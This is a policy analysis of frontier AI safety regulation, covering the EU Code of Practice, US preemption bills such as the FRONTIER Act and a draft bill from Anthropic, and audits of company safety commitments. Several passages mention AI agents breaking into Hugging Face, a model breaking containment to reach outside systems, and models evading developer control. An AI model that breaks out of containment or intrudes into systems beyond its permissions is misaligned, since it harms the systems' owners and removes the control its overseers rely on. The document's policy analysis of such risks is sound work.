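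Two European startups that trained their own models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for lighter duties on models. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) warned that the three governments' change of position could jeopardise the entire Act. The episode counts against the theory that safety rules mainly protect the largest developers, because small European companies and large American ones all wanted lighter duties.

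That month, *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, concluded that large technology companies had largely kept requirements for foundation models out of the Act. But in December negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They left the details to a code of practice, so supporters of codes got part of what they wanted, but with penalties for noncompliance.

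Safety frameworks cannot have had much influence on this outcome. Anthropic had published its framework only three months before the deal, OpenAI published its own about ten days after it, and Google followed in May 2024. Any influence the frameworks had on European rules came through the code.

### How the Code of Practice works

The Act sets the duties and the Code of Practice explains how to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and attack. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer that doesn't sign the code must prove compliance in another way.

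CSET writes that regulators will presume a company that signs the code of practice complies with the AI Act, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Under the Act, companies get the formal presumption only by following European technical standards. Signatories mainly benefit from less paperwork and more certainty about what the regulator expects.

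Ten of the code's 12 commitments are in its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to perhaps five to 15 companies worldwide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A signatory first writes a safety framework that defines measurable tiers of risk, explains which risks the company considers acceptable and why, describes the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when the company's models will reach the next one. Within five business days of approving the framework, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

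Under the code, a company must carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model, with a safety margin in case, for example, tests underestimate the model or users get around its safeguards. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but its commitment under the code remained, although Anthropic still writes the first definition of "acceptable".

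The company then sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the release date. The report must justify the decision to proceed and state what would make that justification invalid. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can compare the company's summary with what the model did. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report every six months. It has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

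Under the European code, the public sees much less than the regulator does. Companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which gives journalists and researchers more information than the European code does, though the code gives the regulator more than California's law.

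### What the code added to company practice

The code's basic design, which ties safeguards to levels of risk, came from the companies' own frameworks. But its standards go beyond what most companies had written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

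| What the code asks for | What Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers and reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept |
| Open-ended tests for unexpected dangers | Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks |
| A senior risk executive who does not also run research or products (one accepted way to comply) | The median score was 0%; Anthropic scored 75% |
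| Internal audit or an equivalent (also one accepted way to comply) | Seven companies scored 0% |
| A log explaining every change to the framework | Some companies weakened commitments without a clear justification |

These scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and a company may have a risk officer without mentioning one in its framework. The benchmark is also demanding for a young industry. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap came from practices that at least one company had already adopted. A code can require all signatories to adopt such practices, and supporters of disclosure say this is how voluntary documents should strengthen law.

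The code also went beyond company frameworks by requiring every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The other three dangers that signatories must assess, mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, were already common in company frameworks. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the final code appeared. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in a version dated 22 September 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Google had signed the code by then, but it may have made the change for other reasons.

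In November 2025 the evaluator METR drafted a model framework for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which draws mainly on the code and secondarily on existing company policies and SB 53. The code, which earlier company documents had helped shape, was now a template for new ones.

### Who influenced the drafts

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024. They included Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, and Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the paper that recommended starting with principles and adding rules later. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Drafts followed in November, December and March, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

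Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, alleged that model developers had much better access than everyone else. The AI Office invited them to special workshops with the experts, and nearly half of those invited were American companies. Other participants had to submit questions in advance and could not speak freely in the large meetings. They got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were possible. Google complained that other groups heavily outnumbered developers. Both complaints could be true, but a private workshop gives participants more influence than a meeting of hundreds of people.

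The investigation also found that consultants helping the AI Office had ties to the industry. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The consultants did not write the code, but insiders said they summarised participants' comments for the people who did.

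The companies' private lobbying papers are better evidence than the complaints about access. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. That draft also weakened the copyright rules. Instead of checking the copyright status of third-party datasets, companies would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. The drafters also removed the previous version's numerical performance indicators. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act expressed "grave concern" that the drafts were diluting it, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

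The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but not that they persuaded the drafters. The drafters may have thought discrimination was easier to control in particular products, such as hiring software. The final code leaves discrimination off its list of four dangers, although companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other dangers. If company frameworks limited the European rules, they most plausibly did so by contributing to this omission, since most of them focused on catastrophes and did not cover discrimination.

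The industry thought even the later drafts were too strict. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, called the second draft's rules "overly prescriptive", and the trade group CCIA argued on its blog, Project DisCo, that the drafting had gone wrong early on. The companies had a point about outside testing, because the Act's binding articles do not explicitly require independent evaluators, while the code normally does. The drafters kept that requirement despite the companies' objections.

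The companies also had help from the US government. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleged that a few American companies had exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he may have been well informed, but the article includes no documents to support the claim.

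### Who signed

The Commission wanted the largest companies to sign, which gave those companies leverage. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that companies could try to weaken the text by threatening not to sign. The threat was less powerful than it seemed, because a company that refused would still have to obey the Act.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the 21 full signatories to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are absent.

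Meta had said in February 2025, months before the final text, that it would not sign the code. In a confidential paper on the second draft, it complained of "regulatory overreach". Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, confirmed the refusal on 18 July, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had updated its own safety framework four days earlier, so it did not object to having one. Its early refusal suggests that it objected more to the European approach than to particular clauses in the final version.

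xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. This fits what a nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory, that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Publishing and following a safety framework probably cost companies less than a dispute over the material they had used to train their models.

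### Lobbying over the Omnibus

After the code came into use, lobbying shifted to the Act itself. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had already asked on 3 July 2025 for a two-year pause in its main duties, including those for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties on models began on schedule that August. But in November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data and AI rules that it presented as simplification.

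LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the proposals with the positions of large technology companies and their associations. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) also calls the process deregulation for the benefit of business. LobbyControl's comparison can show that companies got changes they wanted, but many European manufacturers and several governments also wanted delays.

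The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI part of the package on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the changes took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), legislators also gave existing systems until 2 December 2026 to meet labelling duties that would otherwise have applied in August. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that labelling would make a high-risk classification unnecessary for systems like its own, and the changes delayed both sets of duties.

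The Commission's proposal did not weaken the systemic-risk duties behind the code's safety chapter, so it gave the companies that train the most capable models less relief than it gave companies that use AI in hiring or medical devices. The leading developers had signed the code, so it would have been hard for them to argue that they needed more time to write a safety framework.

### Who decides whether a framework is good enough

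The main difference from American state laws such as SB 53 is that a European regulator can judge a framework inadequate. Companies must assess and reduce systemic risk, and following their own frameworks does not by itself meet that duty.

Suppose a developer's classifiers block 99% of requests for help with a dangerous virus, and the developer calls that rate acceptable in its framework. The AI Office could read the unredacted reasoning and reply that the safety margin is too small, especially if competitors already block 99.9%. Under the code, companies are often expected to match at least the state of the art, so one careful company can raise the standard for the others. The standard could also stagnate if none of them improved.

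The Act lets the Commission back up such a judgement by demanding information, testing a model itself, ordering safeguards or having a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

The company still makes the first judgement, and no official has to approve a model before its release. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies keep considerable discretion over what their duties mean, partly because legislators added general-purpose models late and left the provisions vague. The AI Office can also use this vagueness to demand more. It has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026, and how strict they are therefore depends on whether it is willing to tell a developer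 that its framework isn't good enough.

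## Whether a federal law is worth the loss of state laws

Congress could override the state laws on frontier AI, but supporters of preemption have learned that they must offer something in return. They now propose that Congress require developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits, and that states give up the power to regulate the same subjects.

### How preemption became a trade

In 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill without offering federal rules to replace state laws. Amodei objected in a newspaper essay that June. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes him warning of "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates opposition to preemption, since Ted Cruz voted with the majority but continued to support a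 moratorium. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Republicans who wanted preemption therefore needed Democratic votes. LawAI reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts to join him. Trahan wrote that she came to support a bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

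On 4 June 2026 the two released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but not how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The audit and disclosure duties would have expired with the preemption unless Congress renewed them, so if Congress had deadlocked, the states would have regained their powers but no federal rules would have remained.

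The draft overrode more state law than it replaced. It overrode state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, whatever the laws' purpose. Trahan's office confirmed that this included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Audits for catastrophic risk do little to help a musician find out whether a company trained a model on her songs. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, objected to overriding state laws. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

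Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They put the rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July with narrower preemption.

### What the FRONTIER Act offers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company must also publish a framework, follow it and pay for an annual compliance audit if, over the past three years, it has both earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A startup that spent $5 billion on AI development but earned no more than $50 million in that period would therefore be exempt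 from these additional duties.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. Unlike a compliance auditor, this organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and it reports at least every six months. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires such an outside review, so this requirement is the bill's main addition to existing protection.

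The standard for that judgement is fairly weak. The bill treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if a $1 billion safeguard could remove nine-tenths of the danger, because the bill, unlike a duty of reasonable care such as the one in SB 1047, doesn't require developers to consider whether an extra precaution is worth its cost.

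If the verification organisation finds the precautions inadequate, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the organisation then has a week to give its opinion of the plan. The bill does not itself require the developer to adopt the organisation's recommendations. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, and those requirements could make some recommendations mandatory.

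The government gets much more power if a danger is imminent. The verification organisation must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding it. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency the secretary can skip that step. This first suspension order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing at the department, but a court can lift the order during those 45 days only if the developer raises a constitutional claim.

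To keep the suspension in place, the secretary must issue a final order based on written findings. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with new findings. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. Anyone who breaks an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators also risk up to ten years in prison.

In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Despite the word "new", the bill would also stop states from enforcing existing laws of this kind. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. The bill would also block planned audit rules, such as the Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months.

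States would keep some power over enforcement. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the developers' reports and sue for federal penalties themselves, although the US attorney general could take over a case. This matters if a federal administration doesn't want to enforce the law.

The preemption is narrower than the list of targets suggests. It covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, so a state could apparently still ban releases that posed an unreasonable risk, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025. States would also keep laws protecting children and laws that apply to businesses generally, including most liability law.

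### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing its own bill to congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

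Developers would pay independent evaluators to assess them, but could not tie the payment to the result. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce, which would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could request a suspension. The bill would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

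Anthropic told Reuters that the draft represented its public framework of June 2026. The table compares both with the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Main dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; serious crimes by models acting alone; loss of control | For blocking a model: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
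| When the government can seek to block a model | Significant risk of catastrophe, among other grounds | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same figures as the FRONTIER Act |
| Evaluators | Agencies could rate them and assign them to developers | Commerce licenses those that assess the largest developers | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
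| Who blocks a model | An agency, or a court under one option | The Secretary of Commerce; courts review final orders | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Power to update the rules | An agency reviews coverage yearly and may update guidance | Commerce writes minimum requirements and reviews them yearly | Almost none |
| What states lose | Some powers, but only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | The same, plus the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

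The threshold drew much of the early criticism. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) concluded that the government could not regulate a model likely to kill only a few people. This overstates the problem, because the threshold limits when the government can block a model, while the duties to test, publish and report apply whether or not a model meets it. The FRONTIER Act also uses the same figures. The magazine is right that Anthropic's list of dangers leaves out harms such as large-scale fraud. The FRONTIER Act would cover fraud by a model acting without human oversight, if the losses were large enough.

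Developers would hire and pay their own evaluators under both bills, so the main difference is who vouches for the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act has the Commerce Department check that a verification organisation is competent and independent, and revoke its licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators vouch for themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Ball's plan for private regulators uses collective punishment to address the same problem.

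### The dispute over blocking a model

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model already on sale can guide an ordinary biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, and that the developer's safeguards have failed. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary suspend the model on the day the evaluator's report arrived, while Anthropic's draft would let the developer keep selling it until Commerce had written its case and convinced a judge.

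The draft would make that case hard to win. According to Hashim, Commerce would need to show why the model was dangerous without relying on the evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He added that Commerce would have to explain why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe.

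Calvin thought the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does, because it would also stop state courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. Courts have general powers to order a defendant to stop dangerous conduct, and states had started trying to use them. thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI asked for the company to be stopped from further testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. A judge might well refuse such a broad request, but under Anthropic's draft a state court might be unable to grant even a narrow one.

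Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, called it unacceptable to circulate such a bill while Republicans still controlled Congress. He thought Anthropic was giving up important state laws for some transparency and little enforcement. He also thought it feared government action against itself more than the government's ability to control the whole industry. Hashim agreed that the company seemed to be protecting itself from an unpredictable administration.

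Anthropic had reason to worry, because the government had used export controls to cut off access to two of its models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July. The FRONTIER Act would replace such improvised action with a defined procedure, but a hostile secretary could still suspend a model for up to 45 days before a court reviewed the evidence. At Anthropic's reported revenue of $65 billion a year, 45 days of sales come to about $8 billion. An order against one model would cost the company less, but the threat alone could give an administration leverage over it.

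Bullock was more favourable to Anthropic for this reason. He called its draft "pretty reasonable" and said even someone who took safety seriously might reasonably limit emergency powers that a president could abuse. He also preferred some of its terms to the FRONTIER Act's, including its requirement that auditors work continuously and its rules on what they can see. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. But Bullock still considered the draft weaker overall, because it gave Commerce almost no power to write rules and because support for safety legislation had grown since July.

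The risk of abuse justifies having a judge quickly review a suspension, but it is a weaker reason to make the government get permission first. A law could let Commerce suspend a model immediately and require a judge to review the decision within a few days. That would protect the public during an emergency and spare the company a 45-day suspension based on weak evidence.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, compared the draft's court procedure to emergency action on workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz answered that workplace-safety law lets the government seek a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer first. He also thought the comparison understated the danger, because an advanced model could do irreversible damage. Cimino did accept that the standard "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed".

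Cimino said Anthropic had taken the threshold figures from California law and was willing to reconsider them. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below the threshold and triggered nothing. He was probably wrong about reporting, since Cimino said the draft would require a company to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. His objection was stronger on blocking, because an attack like that might not justify a suspension unless officials could show that something far worse was imminent.

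Cimino also mentioned that the draft let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, a change Anthropic had made after the summer's incidents. Mowshowitz called this a big improvement and said it would have been politically impossible earlier. But the FRONTIER Act had included a similar power in July.

Cimino promised to make clear that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft already preserved ordinary liability law and state laws on child protection and whistleblowers. Anthropic was also working on stricter incident reporting, ways to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, and policies for adjusting the pace of AI development.

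These changes would answer several of the objections. But Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and so failed the company's own condition for including preemption. Anthropic could say the draft matched its framework only because the framework had offered Congress a choice between stronger and weaker powers. Bores was right that the draft was weaker on two points: it used the option under which Commerce would have to go to court, and it left out the idea of agencies rating and assigning evaluators.

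### When a federal law would leave a gap

Even a bill with strong duties could reduce protection if it overrode state laws before those duties took effect. The FRONTIER Act has this problem. It doesn't delay its preemption, so states would have to stop enforcing their laws when the president signed it, but developers would have a year to publish the federal frameworks and begin following them. During that year, California could no longer fine a company for breaking the framework it had published under SB 53.

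The gap could last much longer for adequacy checks. The largest developers would need to hire a verification organisation within a year of Commerce licensing the first one able to take on the work. If Commerce never licensed one, the duty would never begin, yet states still could not require their own audits. Only the annual compliance audits would start whether or not Commerce licensed an organisation. Anthropic's system of self-certified evaluators is less vulnerable to an unwilling agency, but the trade-off is weaker checks on the evaluators.

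Congress could avoid most of the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins. It could also revive the state duty if Commerce missed a deadline. Companies would then have a reason to help the federal system start on time, because a delay would keep them under the differing state laws they wanted to escape.

The FRONTIER Act would also leave gaps in coverage, because Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. This would spare small companies as training gets cheaper, but a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and better methods could be as dangerous as today's frontier models and remain outside the law. States couldn't necessarily fill the gap, because the bar on their incident-reporting rules applies to AI model developers in general, while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier developers.

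The ability to strengthen the rules matters even more if preemption is permanent. The June draft would have returned power to the states after three years, but preemption under the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not expire. The Act does let Commerce strengthen its requirements for frameworks as the technology changes. Anthropic's draft would allow almost none of this flexibility, so once Congress had overridden the state laws, only Congress could make the rules substantially stricter.

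The FRONTIER Act would therefore probably add protection if the Commerce Department wrote demanding rules and licensed good evaluators promptly. If the department did neither, the Act could leave the public with little more protection than state laws already provide, while stopping the states from doing better. Anthropic's draft is a worse trade because it makes dangerous models harder to block and takes more power from the states.

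### Trahan's rewrite and the new Congress

According to Broadband Breakfast, on 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would use floor preemption, leaving more protective state laws in force. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, a state could require a report within 24 hours but could not allow 15 days, as California does.

This would remove most of the risk in trading state laws for a federal one. If Commerce wrote weak rules, a state could write stronger ones, and Congress would not have to predict in 2027 which safeguards developers will need in 2035. According to Politico, as cited in Lau and colleagues, the revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

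The exact wording will still matter, because safety laws are harder to rank than minimum wages. A state law might set a shorter deadline but cover fewer companies, or require more frequent audits but allow lower fines. If courts compared whole laws, a state could lose a strong provision because the rest of its law was weaker. Comparing one duty at a time would preserve more protection, though companies would have to follow the strictest version of each rule. Trahan has not released the full text, so it is unclear which comparison she intends.

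Floor preemption would give companies much less of what they wanted from a federal law. They would get a common minimum but could still face different requirements in California and New York. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit state or federal regulation. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

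*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was drafting a separate bill with Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune. Gold's sources considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Obernolte, meanwhile, hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, which gives Trahan a reason to wait. Existing state laws remain in force while Congress negotiates, so their supporters can keep those protections without accepting a bad deal. The drawback of waiting is that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act in its agreed form lets a state stop a dangerous release, and the federal government has no dedicated procedure for doing so.

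A Democratic majority also can't pass a bill alone. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him, assuming every member voted. Those Republicans could demand broader preemption in return for their votes.

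## Whether companies do what they publish, with and without a legal duty

A law that requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks is most useful if developers would otherwise violate them. Two research teams have examined what companies promised voluntarily and how much of it outsiders can confirm. There is less evidence about legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Six months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in tested both the company's promises and the state's reporting rules.

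### An audit of the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. For example, the promise to attack models before release to find dangerous behaviour became three indicators: whether the company's staff did this, whether outsiders did, and whether the tests covered the risks listed in the text.

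A company earned a point if its own publications gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers read policies, research papers, system cards and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports, so companies largely controlled their scores by deciding what to publish.

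The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned some points there, and the other 11 companies earned none.

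A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their practices. A company might keep quiet about how it guards its model weights because the details would help a thief. Some signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. A company that kept all 30 promises but documented only half of them would score 50%, the same as a company that kept only half.

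A point is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers could not inspect the practices that companies described. It also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI, for example, already had outsiders testing its models before it signed. Still, the audit found that 17 months after the first companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the signatories had promised. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments include a deadline, such as six months, for companies to publicly report what they have done on each promise.

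### An audit of the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an audit of 12 company frameworks. They made 780 judgements and published the quotation and reasoning behind each one. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who inside the company makes and checks these decisions.

The researchers wanted companies to state the most risk they would accept and then set thresholds in pairs, one for a model's capability and one for its safeguards. For example, a framework might say that if a model can guide biology graduates through a particular laboratory task, its classifiers must block at least 99.9% of dangerous requests. An outsider could later check both thresholds. The researchers also wanted the framework to commit the company to pausing if it could not reach 99.9%.

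| Subject | Median score | Score if a company matched the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding which risks are acceptable | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%, compared with Anthropic's 34%. The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries without new research, for example by appointing a risk officer. Even the best practices combined score only 39% on deciding which risks are acceptable, perhaps because some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

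The vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies keep their promises. Under many frameworks, a company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". Such promises are hard to break, so a company could comply fully and still do very little. Several companies also measure their risk against their competitors', which would let standards fall across the industry without anyone breaking a commitment. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

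The researchers acknowledge that some of their scoring was subjective and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A careful company with a short framework would therefore score badly. The audit also covers too few of the companies that had promised a framework. At least 16 had agreed in Seoul to publish one by February 2025, but only 12 companies had done so by the time of the audit, so at least four signatories were ten months late.

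### Changed promises and late reports

Neither team could see what happened inside the companies. Most known lapses became public because a company changed a published text, missed a deadline or released a model without its report.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days later than its policy required. The delay was trivial, but outsiders would probably not have discovered it otherwise.

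Anthropic's removal of the pause pledge in February 2026 was much more important, although it did not violate the policy, which allowed amendments. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that pausing while others continued would help nobody, but competitors were already advancing quickly when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023. An audit that checked only whether Anthropic followed its current policy would miss the change.

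OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. In the same revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it thought its usage rules were a better way to handle it.

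Google's dispute was about timing. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card 22 days later, on 16 April. Google said the March version was experimental and that it had planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. By that standard the card was early, because general release came in June. But paying subscribers had been using the model since March, and they faced much the same risks whether or not Google called it experimental.

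In an open letter that August, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The critics had a better case under the White House commitments, in which Google had promised reports on all significant new public releases. Neither text set a deadline, so the dispute was partly over what counted as a release.

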